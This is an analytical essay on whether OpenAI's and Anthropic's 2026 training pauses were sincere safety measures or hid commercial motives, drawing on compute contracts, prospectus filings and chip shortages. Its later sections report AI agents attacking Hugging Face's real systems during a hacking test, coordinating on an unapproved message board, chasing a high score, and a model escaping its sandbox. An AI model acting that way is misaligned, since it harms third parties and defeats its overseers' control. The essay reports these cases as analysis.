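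OpenAI's own figures show how hard this kind of evidence is to interpret. *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports what the company disclosed on 6 September about the week after it restricted Astra. Chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the cut. If these two groups account for all the chips in question, the total fell by only about 2%, which counts against the idea that OpenAI was trying to use less compute overall. The figures are not enough to support an entry of "compute moved to customers" in the table, because they only show chips moving to other models. Some of those chips may have been used for research, including the safety work that the pause was meant to make room for.

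The result also depends on the starting odds. Given the same evidence, someone who initially thinks a hidden commercial reason is three times as likely as a sincere pause will end up giving it a 72% probability, while someone who initially thinks the reverse will end up at 22%. Much of the disagreement between Newport and the critics may come from different starting odds, since it is more about what people at the labs are generally like than about what happened in July.

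The 46% includes every case in which safety alone would not have been enough to cause the pause, even if the lab needed both reasons or told the truth about both. So the probability of a cover is lower. If there were a 50% chance (another invented number) that such a lab had deliberately hidden its commercial reason, the probability of a cover would be 23%.

The same arithmetic is much less favourable to Anthropic's November delay. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, and if the Hugging Face break-in counts in OpenAI's favour, the lack of a comparable trigger has to count against Anthropic. With the invented numbers, the probability of no such incident is 0.7 if the lab would not have paused on safety grounds alone and 0.2 if it would have. Combined with financial pressure, that ratio of 3.5 raises the suspicion from 50% to about 80% before anyone has looked at what happened to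 the chips. The result depends heavily on the 0.2, which assumes that labs rarely stop for safety unless something has just gone wrong. That assumption would not hold for a lab that acts on forecasts of what its next model might do, so for this delay the more useful evidence is whether Anthropic had held back because of a forecast before, at a time when it had nothing to gain.

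## Does pausing a training run save money?

Pausing a training run for a few weeks leaves most of its cost in place, because a lab pays for its chips by the month or the year, under contracts it signed long before deciding what to run on them. Critics who suspect the labs of pausing to save cash take for granted that a run costs less once it stops. A pause does free the chips for other work, so what the lab gains depends mainly on whether it has a better use for them.

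### Where the money goes

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, came out on 26 October. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), the company spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. On those figures, research made up 80% of the $12.1 billion total. But figures from Sacra, a firm that studies private companies, imply that Anthropic's whole compute bill for those six months was about $8.9 billion. Kahn's research figure may include costs other than compute. If the serving figure is right and the rest of Sacra's total went on research, the research share was about 73%.

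Spending was probably split more evenly between research and serving in 2025. At Kahn's growth rate, serving would have cost about $1 billion in the first half of that year and a little more than doubled by 2026. Total compute spending rose much faster, from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026, according to Sacra. This suggests that most of the new money went to research.

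"Research" here covers both thousands of experiments and the final runs that produce a finished model, and these totals don't separate the two. A lab can easily stop one and continue the other, as OpenAI did in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, not all of its research. So even if research takes three quarters of a lab's compute, a pause may affect only a small part of that.

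The critics are right that a lab determined to spend much less would have to cut research, because there isn't much else to cut. But it would also have to get out of its contracts.

### Which bills stop

Anthropic rents nearly all of its hardware. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, whereas by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of promised purchases from cloud companies, much of which Anthropic must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. (Estimates of its total commitments run from $542 billion to about $800 billion, depending on what they include.)

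*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these contracts last between one and 20 years. They include five-year leases, with rent of $125.2 billion before interest, for data centres that partners will run on Anthropic's behalf. If Anthropic pays that rent in equal instalments, it will owe about $960 million every two weeks, whether or not the chips are in use.

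Under one of its largest contracts, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its Colossus data centres. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute* reports that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, and inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude* gives the same terms. That notice period is too long for cancelling to save money during a short pause. A lab that gave notice on the first day of a four-week pause would keep paying for about two months after it resumed training, and would then lose the chips.

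A lab that owns its chips doesn't save their purchase price by pausing either, because it has already paid for them. Accountants spread that price over the chips' useful life as depreciation, and the charge continues while the chips are idle. The charge reflects a real loss. As Osmonbekov (2026) mentions in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, AI hardware can lose its value within a few years, so a chip left idle for a month loses a month of a short useful life.

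If a lab or its landlord borrowed to buy the chips, the loan payments also remain due during a pause. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that Broadcom and Google, which benefit when more of Google's AI chips go into use, have agreed to bear part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic or its partner Fluidstack stops paying. This makes the loans cheaper, but the borrowers still owe the payments.

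During its delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It is not dismissing them, so the delay doesn't save money on their salaries either.

Electricity is probably the only large running cost that falls on the day a run stops, since idle chips draw much less power. Whether the lab or the data centre's owner keeps the saving depends on the contract.

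### Two weeks on 100,000 chips

Suppose a lab pauses a run on 100,000 chips for two weeks, or 336 hours. The pause frees 33.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the lab's bill for those two weeks is $84 million.

1. The lab has a fixed contract and leaves the chips idle. It saves at most the electricity. The SpaceX deal covers about 300 megawatts for roughly 220,000 chips, or 1.4 kilowatts each, so 100,000 chips would use about 46,000 megawatt-hours in two weeks. At an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour that costs $3.2 million, less than 4% of the rent.
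2. The lab can cancel the rental at once and without a penalty. It saves up to $84 million.
3. The lab gives the chips to customers it had been turning away, who pay an assumed $4 per chip-hour. It still owes the rent, but it takes in an extra $134 million.

We can check the assumed rent against the SpaceX contract. Dividing $1.25 billion a month by 220,000 chips gives about $7.80 per chip-hour. This is probably too high, because the payment also buys capacity at a second site that the chip count may leave out. At that price, cancelling the rental would save $261 million, which can serve as an upper limit.

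Even this saving would be small for Anthropic. Sacra reports that the company's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day. Cancelling 100,000 chips for two weeks would therefore save one to two and a half days of that spending, and only under a kind of contract that Anthropic is not known to have.

The third case may be too cautious. It assumes that a chip costing $2.50 an hour earns $4, or $1.60 of revenue per dollar of cost. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of the year on serving costs of $2.4 billion, or about $6.80 per dollar. If the freed chips earned at that rate, they would bring in about $570 million in two weeks. But at $2.50 an hour, Anthropic's serving costs correspond to roughly 220,000 chips, so another 100,000 would immediately expand its serving capacity by 45%. To earn that much, it would need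 enough waiting customers to fill the added capacity at its usual prices.

Moving the chips from training to serving users also takes some engineering, since a cluster set up for one large run isn't automatically ready to answer millions of small requests. Anthropic seems well placed to do this. Forlini describes software, built over years, that assigns the company's jobs to chips from its different suppliers. A lab could also rent spare chips to another company, as SpaceX does on a huge scale, but few companies would want them for only two weeks.

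A short pause saves very little cash, but it can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a lab with more customers than it can serve. OpenAI said publicly in September 2026 that it was in that position.

### OpenAI turns customers away

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first to only a handful of business customers. Osmonbekov writes that the company limited access to allow time to expand its computing capacity. Once ordinary subscribers could use the model, demand exceeded supply. On 9 September OpenAI's head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, called the demand "unprecedented" and warned that the company might have to stop selling some subscriptions. The next day OpenAI closed its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan to new customers and to upgrades from cheaper plans.

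Sottiaux wrote that this plan, which allowed 20 times as much use as the cheaper Plus plan, put the most strain on the system. He said OpenAI wanted to take "the smallest step" that would keep access as broad as possible, and that it was working on adding capacity. Existing subscribers kept their accounts, and new customers could still buy the $100 plan. The API, OpenAI's paid interface for other companies, also stayed open.

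The $200 Pro plan reopened on 30 September, after 20 days. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*, reports that it now came with about half the previous allowance, measured by what the same use would cost through the API. OpenAI argued that cheaper models would make up for this. That was roughly true for GPT-6 Sol, whose API price had just halved. But Astra's price had not changed, so heavy Astra users got about half as much for the same money. OpenAI also introduced a $500 plan with 25 times the Plus allowance, according to 新浪财经's *OpenAI停售三周的Pro订阅今天重开…* (2026). A company with plenty of spare chips would have had less reason to ration its most popular model.

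The shortage was real, then, and it overlapped with the second training halt.

| Date (2026) | Training | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | OpenAI goes ahead with its largest reinforcement learning run | Astra not yet on sale |
| 3 September | | OpenAI releases Astra to a few businesses |
| 10 September | | OpenAI closes the $200 plan to new customers |
| 20 September | A research model gets out of its sandbox | Plan still closed |
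| 25 September | OpenAI announces a halt for its newest models | Plan still closed |
| 30 September | Halt continues | Plan reopens with about half the allowance |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces the restart | |

The order of events counts against the idea that the summer pauses were meant to free chips for customers. OpenAI's two-week halt ended before Astra went on sale, and its largest run went ahead six days before the launch. If OpenAI had been using safety pauses to free chips, early September would have been the obvious time to hold that run back a little longer. Instead, it went ahead with the run and then turned away paying customers.

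A commercial motive is harder to rule out for the September halt. OpenAI stopped training its newest models during a shortage, and five days later it could sell the $200 plan again. The company may have moved chips from training to customers, but the timing would also fit if the halt had nothing to do with the reopening. Halving the allowance makes room for new subscribers without any extra chips, and OpenAI had been looking for capacity since at least the start of the month. The sandbox escape also gave OpenAI a separate reason to stop training.

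OpenAI is not known to have linked the training pauses to the closed plan. Sottiaux wrote that the company was "pulling all the levers possible", which could include borrowing chips from researchers, but he didn't list the levers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports the earlier training pauses and the closed plan together, under a line about a "double-pause", but does not suggest that one supplied chips for the other. The most direct evidence would be a record of which jobs ran on which chips between 25 and 30 September, but OpenAI has not published one. Outsiders could also check whether OpenAI ran short of chips again after training resumed in October, but the result would be hard to interpret because the company expected large deliveries of new hardware in the second half of the year.

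Using the freed chips to serve these customers would also have brought in little money. *OpenAI将重新开放200美元套餐，但Tibo被骂惨了*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a subscriber who used the old plan to its limit consumed about $14,000 worth of service a month at API prices, and so paid one seventieth of the list price. If list price corresponds to the $4 per chip-hour in the example above, the freed chips would bring in less than 6 cents an hour each, or about $2 million over two weeks instead of $134 million. Few people use a plan to its limit, so the true figure would be higher. Still, OpenAI had closed the plan that used the most chips per dollar charged, while keeping its full-price service open. The case for a large hidden profit from the September halt is therefore weaker than the shortage alone suggests.

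OpenAI also told customers openly that it had too few chips, as it did in November 2023, when it stopped selling the Plus plan for a time after a surge in use. A company that admits to a shortage when it turns away paying customers has less reason to invent a security problem to hide one. It may still have some reason, because a shortage caused by popularity is flattering, whereas investors might be less pleased to hear that research on the next model had stopped to make room for subscribers.

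Holding back a finished model also saves serving capacity. When Astra first went on sale, its lab restricted the release for this reason and said so. One could suspect that Anthropic held back its Mythos models for the same reason. Siegler says the industry's caution began with those models, and he attributes it to what they could do for and against computer security. Anthropic certainly wanted more chips that spring, since it began signing its contracts with SpaceX in May, but that is far from showing that it could have released Mythos Preview widely with more chips.

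### Putting off a run that has not begun

Postponing a run differs from halting one because the lab may not yet have paid for everything the run needs. It can sign a contract later, let a short rental lapse, or wait to order equipment. Anthropic's November delay is the clearest example, and could in principle have saved far more than OpenAI's halts.

Most of that saving would be temporary. If a lab delays $1 billion of spending by six weeks, it keeps only the interest, which at 8% a year is about $9 million. It also loses six weeks of sales from the new model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Assuming the next model would raise that by 5%, a six-week delay would cost about $390 million in sales. Part of that would have gone on serving customers, but the loss would still be many times the interest. Waiting can also save money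 if chip prices are falling, but only on chips the lab has not already promised to buy.

The saving is permanent if the lab would otherwise have rented extra chips only for those six weeks, and critics can find some support for their case in Anthropic's accounts. Its compute and infrastructure bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.86 billion in the third. Sacra reports that about $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term compute at higher prices, and that Anthropic blamed this for most of the fall in its profit margin. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72.

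If Anthropic was still renting chips at that rate in November, and if it wanted all of them for pretraining, a six-week delay would have saved it about $2.3 billion. Both conditions are guesses. The figures don't show what the short-term chips were for, and Anthropic may well have rented them to serve its customers, whose use was growing each month. It probably wasn't desperate for the money either, as it had just raised $81 billion by selling shares, according to Ortutay.

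A shortage of chips is the more plausible commercial reason for this delay. Companies don't usually pay extra for short rentals if they have enough capacity, so Anthropic was probably short of capacity between July and September. Mowshowitz expects it to need more than it has contracted for. By October its deals with SpaceX had grown to as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, and Forlini reports that many of its other contracts start during 2026 and 2027. The chips for the November run may not have been ready, or they may have been more useful for serving customers over the holidays.

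But the quarterly figures end on 30 September and don't show how many chips Anthropic had free when the run was due to begin. Anthropic moved some of its inference engineers, who get more answers out of each chip, to safety work. This is mild evidence that it wasn't delaying training to serve its customers, because a lab that couldn't keep up with demand would want those engineers to stay where they were.

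## Were the labs cutting back or running out of progress?

If OpenAI or Anthropic had been retrenching behind a safety announcement, there should have been some other signs between the middle of 2026 and December, such as cancelled contracts, smaller equipment orders, layoffs, fewer product releases or a fundraising shortfall. A company that has to save money rarely does it by stopping one training run. Anthropic is easier to check because it had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. OpenAI's training halts were more drastic, but the accusation is harder to test there because the company stayed private.

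### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its prospectus on 2 November. The figures below are from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), except the first-quarter figures, which are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
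| First | $4.7 billion | – | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $0.6 billion |

Growth slowed a lot after the spring, but a company whose revenue rises by almost half in three months doesn't usually need to cut back. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on the $5 billion of expensive short-term compute and a $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation matching programme. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic was therefore paying a premium for extra chips in the same quarter that it switched off some of its reinforcement learning, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to spend less.

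Little of Anthropic's net loss came from its operations, although the total looks much more like distress. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) puts the loss at $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. Operations account for only about $1.3 billion of that. Most of the first-half loss came from notes that convert into Anthropic shares. When the shares gain value, so does the company's debt to the noteholders, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss although no money has left the company. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow in the first half was positive.

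Anthropic was also taking on more commitments rather than getting out of its contracts. On 2 November it put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The part promised to Google's cloud business had grown from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week, and by the day of the listing the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic also expanded its dealings with SpaceX, although that contract was among the easiest to leave.

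These totals can't rule out a milder kind of retrenchment. A company growing this fast could cut back by growing more slowly than it had planned, and outsiders can't see the plan. Many of the contracts also run for years, so a company that became worried in October would still have large commitments in November.

### What Anthropic told the buyers of its shares

On 1 June, about two months before it halted any training, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. The public version followed on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. Two days before that, the company still planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most $64.4 billion (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It ended up offering 980 million shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in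 an initial public offering.

Some of that money went to selling shareholders. If they sold no more than they had planned to on 17 November, Anthropic itself received about $79 billion before fees, which would bring its cash to roughly $210 billion. At the third quarter's rate of spending, this would pay for all its compute for five years, even with no revenue. A shortage of cash therefore can't plausibly explain the postponement Amodei announced eleven days after the listing.

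The order of events still looks bad, because a company that knew its next model would be late had a reason to keep quiet until it had sold its shares. But Anthropic had already disclosed a pretraining delay before the essay of 30 November. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the model's weights. The company did not name the model, give a date or tell investors whether the delay had changed its release plans.

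This may be the same delay that Amodei described later. The length is about right and the stated purpose is similar, although his essay adds alignment as a second purpose. However, the prospectus describes the delay in the past tense and was written before a run planned for November could have been late, which suggests an earlier delay.

If there was only one delay, Anthropic didn't hide it from buyers of the shares, who knew the essentials more than three weeks before trading began. If there were two, Anthropic had already held back a model once that year for security reasons, which makes it more believable that it would do so again. But it's unclear when Anthropic decided on the second delay, because Amodei wrote only that the decision was recent. If Anthropic made it before 19 November, shareholders might argue that the prospectus should have mentioned it too.

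Anthropic's statements in the prospectus deserve more weight than an essay or a blog post because a false statement there could make the company liable to investors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue if the prospectus misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic had 22 underwriters. Liability can extend to stated motives, because the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in such a document can be an untrue statement of fact if the company did not sincerely hold it. Lawyers for Anthropic and for the banks therefore had good reason to check that the company had postponed a run and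 that it did so because of security.

Signing the prospectus is close to a costly signal in Spence's sense, because a company that lies in one risks losses that an honest company does not. The risk is smaller while the share price is high, since buyers can recover at most the difference between the offering price and what their shares are worth. But nobody writing the prospectus in October could have known how the share price would move.

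The warnings in a prospectus are much weaker evidence than the facts it reports, because a company protects itself by listing every danger its lawyers can think of. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risks take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic told investors that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors' and affect its revenue growth, and that security-related interruptions could delay revenue. It would probably have included these warnings whether or not it meant to slow down, so its statement that it had delayed a run is stronger evidence.

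Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks it understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Even so, he concludes that the company would admit embedded evaluators but would not slow its development alone. He also points out that its business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A month later, the company announced a self-imposed delay. Amodei wrote in the same essay that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic is willing to lose some weeks but not to fall far behind. The delay may then be sincere but weak evidence of what the company would do if safety work needed a year.

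Anthropic's managers also have more freedom than most to lose those weeks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company is legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, and that a company controlled by its founders holds 50.1% of shareholder votes. Outside investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the people who ordered it. Investors didn't seem to dislike this delay, as Ortutay reported that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, though other news may have moved the price.

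Anthropic was a listed company by then, so the essay also carried some legal risk. Knowingly deceiving shareholders about something important is securities fraud wherever the deception appears. A shareholder suing over the essay would have to prove that the company acted knowingly or at least recklessly, which would make the suit much harder to win than one under Section 11.

### OpenAI puts off its listing

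OpenAI did postpone its stock market listing, which can be a sign of trouble. It had filed draft papers by June, as had Anthropic and SpaceX. On 14 September, Huxiu's *曾经拼命加速的AI巨头，终于开始怕AI了* (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided to delay the listing, and that Altman had hinted it could wait if safety problems needed more time. By late October, people expected the listing in 2027, according to the investment newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026). OpenAI therefore explained the delay in much the same way as it explained the training halts.

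Without seeing OpenAI's accounts, outsiders can't rule out that it avoided going public to keep from disclosing its finances, and cited safety because it was a more flattering reason. But this fits poorly with the accusation that OpenAI paused training to save cash. A company short of money normally wants to sell shares, and investors were paying record sums for AI companies that year. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June. For both explanations to be true, OpenAI would have had to be short of cash and afraid that investors would refuse to provide it once they saw the accounts.

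There is little sign that they would have refused. OpenAI's last known funding round closed in March and raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026), a minor site whose figures need caution. That was months before the first halt, so it doesn't show how OpenAI's finances looked in September. Better evidence from that month is that OpenAI had more demand than its chips could serve, and that after it restricted Astra, its chip use rose on other models by almost as much as it fell on Astra-class models.

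Postponing the share sale makes OpenAI's September halt a slightly weaker signal of sincerity than the July one. When OpenAI disclosed the July halt in August, it was still preparing to sell shares and risked alarming potential buyers. By 25 September, it had no imminent sale that a halt could hurt.

Neither lab was releasing fewer models. At the start of September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was warning customers that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic was advertising updated models that would interrupt work less often, and promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, three days after disclosing the end of its second halt. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm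 Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Releases are a slow indicator of progress, though, because a model released in October gets most of its abilities from earlier training. If the summer's halts slowed progress, the effect might not appear in releases until 2027.

Layoffs would be an earlier sign of retrenchment, but coverage of the pauses mentions none at either company. Rojas reported that the engineers who left Anthropic's capability teams moved to safety projects.

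### The sceptics' financial case

On 8 June, before any of the pauses, the technology critic Ed Zitron argued in *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) that the AI industry was heading for a financial crisis. Much of his argument is that the industry cannot afford to slow down, although the title suggests it is already in retreat. He thinks it needs at least $3 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to survive.

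Zitron starts from the 190 gigawatts of data centres that the research firm Sightline Climate counted as planned in February. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, says that each gigawatt costs $80 billion to $100 billion. Zitron puts the total at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion. (Multiplying his own inputs gives $15 trillion to $19 trillion, so he understates his case, though developers may never build many of the centres they have planned.)

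Much of that money has to be borrowed. Zitron estimates that lenders provide barely $250 billion a year for data centres and would have to provide two to four times as much. He cites a *Financial Times* report that banks fear they could "choke" on this debt. Google was selling $85 billion of new shares that June, and Meta was considering a sale of its own. The economist Paul Kedrosky sees such sales as a sign that even the richest technology companies are finding it harder to borrow. Nvidia gets 54% of its revenue from three customers, so it would suffer badly if any of them stopped buying.

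By Zitron's count, Anthropic had promised $375 billion to its suppliers of chips and computing. He argues that it can pay only if it meets its own projection of $174 billion in revenue a year by 2029. inter.capital similarly describes the company as racing to grow its revenue enough to cover a fixed compute bill.

At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow about two and a half times to reach the 2029 figure, which looks less daunting than it did in June. But its commitments are now more than double Zitron's total. The two sums aren't fully comparable, because he counted only deals reported in the press, but Anthropic clearly owes much more than he knew. Investors have good reason to worry, because even $210 billion in cash would cover less than a quarter of what it has promised to pay.

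Financial pressure is a poor reason to pause training, however, because a short pause saves very little cash, and a lab that must grow to meet its contracts needs its next model on time. If Zitron is right, financial pressure should make a lab hurry until its investors or lenders refuse it more money, and then it would have to cut everything at once. In November 2026, investors were still buying more Anthropic shares than the company had first offered.

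Later that month, the Bank of England also warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it more likely that trouble in one place will spread. It also said share prices were "stretched" by some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI earning the profits investors expect.

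Anthropic's relationship with Google is circular because Google has invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend $121.3 billion with Google. If Anthropic struggled, Google could lose both an investment and a customer. Kelvin Wong, an analyst at the trading firm OANDA, told Xinhua that a lasting fall in Anthropic's share price could make investors reconsider the value of other AI companies.

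The Bank was writing about the financial system, and the bonds it counted are mainly those of cloud companies, not OpenAI or Anthropic. Its warning also came after both of OpenAI's halts had ended, so it is more relevant to future pauses. If lenders pull back in 2027 and a lab then announces a safety pause, the commercial explanation will deserve much more weight than it does for 2026.

### Had progress stalled?

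A lab with plenty of money could still want an excuse for disappointing models, as EconoTimes suggested in September. If labs were running out of good training data, the effect should appear first in pretraining, and OpenAI has published measurements of pretraining.

On 22 November OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The company measured the loss on code of its own that its base models had not seen in training. Perplexity expresses the same quantity more intuitively. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about what comes next as if choosing between eight equally likely options.

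Loss normally falls more slowly as models improve. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining error that better models could eliminate. Suppose that fraction is 11% and a lab increases its compute tenfold every year. Over three years, the removable error falls from 1 to 0.89, 0.79 and then 0.70, so the yearly improvement shrinks from 0.11 to about 0.09. A gentle slowdown would therefore be normal, and a lab would not need an excuse for it.

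OpenAI's record shows that progress was speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI wrote in its own post that it was conceivable that AI would bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that forecast, but METR's figure describes progress that had already happened.

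METR did the calculation independently, but OpenAI supplied the measurements and chose to publish them a month after its second halt had ended. If the curve had been disappointing, OpenAI could have withheld it. The measurements also cover only one kind of text, OpenAI's code, and a model that predicts that code much better than its predecessor may have improved less at other things.

The figures for base model loss don't measure progress in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's halts mainly affected. A lab's reinforcement learning could run into trouble even while its pretraining improved rapidly. Astra attracted more subscribers that September than OpenAI could serve, which is some evidence against such trouble at OpenAI, since a model that had stopped improving would be unlikely to draw that much demand.

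The best evidence on Anthropic comes from a METR review of its models' abilities rather than their loss. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

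A model can get much better at well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear way of scoring the result, without improving as much at vaguer work. Readers also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement of that evidence.

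The assessment also appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold its shares, when a report of rapid progress was good for business. But METR separately criticised Anthropic for understating the acceleration in its August risk report, the same month the company switched off some of its training. A company trying to hide a plateau would be likely to exaggerate its progress. Anthropic also warned investors in its amended prospectus of 2 November that AI might soon speed up its research enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy, and it could be sued if that claim were false.

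If Anthropic's models really were improving twice as fast as before, a six-week halt in research would lose as much progress as the company used to make in about twelve weeks. The delay to pretraining lost less than that because some research continued, but Amodei had some reason to call it substantial.

A lab could still have had a bad month or a disappointing model, since METR's figures are averages over many months. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter. He writes that users disliked several of its Opus models, while Astra impressed them. A company in that position has a reason to train its next model sooner, but it might also welcome a respectable explanation for a delay.

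A reader of StanislavKrym's post on LessWrong suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The "delay" would then be an ordinary gap in the schedule presented as a safety measure, and explaining it would require neither a plateau nor a shortage of money. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a blatant trick. The prospectus makes the suggestion less likely if it describes the same delay, since Anthropic would have been calling a routine gap a postponement in a document for which it is legally liable. Otherwise, the answer depends on whether the gap was already in the training plan before the decision. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could ask to see that plan.

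## Do the stated safety reasons fit what the labs did?

It is hard for a lab to invent a safety reason that fits the details of a pause. A lab also has less freedom to pause when it is convenient if a policy written years earlier sets the conditions. Readers can therefore judge each pause by asking whether a documented danger came first, whether an existing policy called for the pause, whether the pause addressed that danger, what changed before work resumed, and whether an outsider could check any of this.

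| Pause (2026) | Documented danger first? | Did existing policy call for it? | Aimed at the danger? | What changed before work resumed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Yes, an attack on another company | OpenAI cited no rule | Yes | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | Of the attack, not of the halt |
| OpenAI, August (Astra) | Yes, worrying test results | Yes, a policy from 2023 | Yes | Tighter security, more refusals of hacking requests | Of Astra's abilities, months later |
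| Anthropic, August | Yes, four incidents | Anthropic cited no rule | Yes, narrowly | Live monitoring, less internet access | Of one incident |
| OpenAI, September | Yes, an escape from a sandbox | Only for the run concerned | Yes, but very broadly | No internet access during training | Very little |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | No | Partly | Work had not yet begun | None of the delay itself |

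The summer pauses do well on most of these questions. OpenAI's September halt and Anthropic's November delay leave more room for doubt.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skills when they attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in outsiders to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unapproved message board. According to Nolan, Redwood thought the agents were chasing a high score and had no longer-term scheme. Outsiders have therefore confirmed the danger, but they studied the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's reasons for stopping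 training.

OpenAI did not cite an existing rule that required the July halt. Its Preparedness Framework bases safeguards on how dangerous a model's abilities are, but the problem in July was that agents had used their abilities against the wrong target. In August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that extended beyond the framework. Its managers chose to stop, so other motives could have influenced them more easily than if a rule had required the halt.

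The scope of the halt fits the danger well. OpenAI first stopped the jobs that could run code or use the internet, which were the most likely to repeat the attack. OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the weakness was in its research systems, and it made sense to interrupt research while keeping ChatGPT available. The attack happened during a test, so the link to reinforcement learning is less direct. But reward hacking in training could teach a model to behave this way, and Nolan reports that both labs saw their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem.

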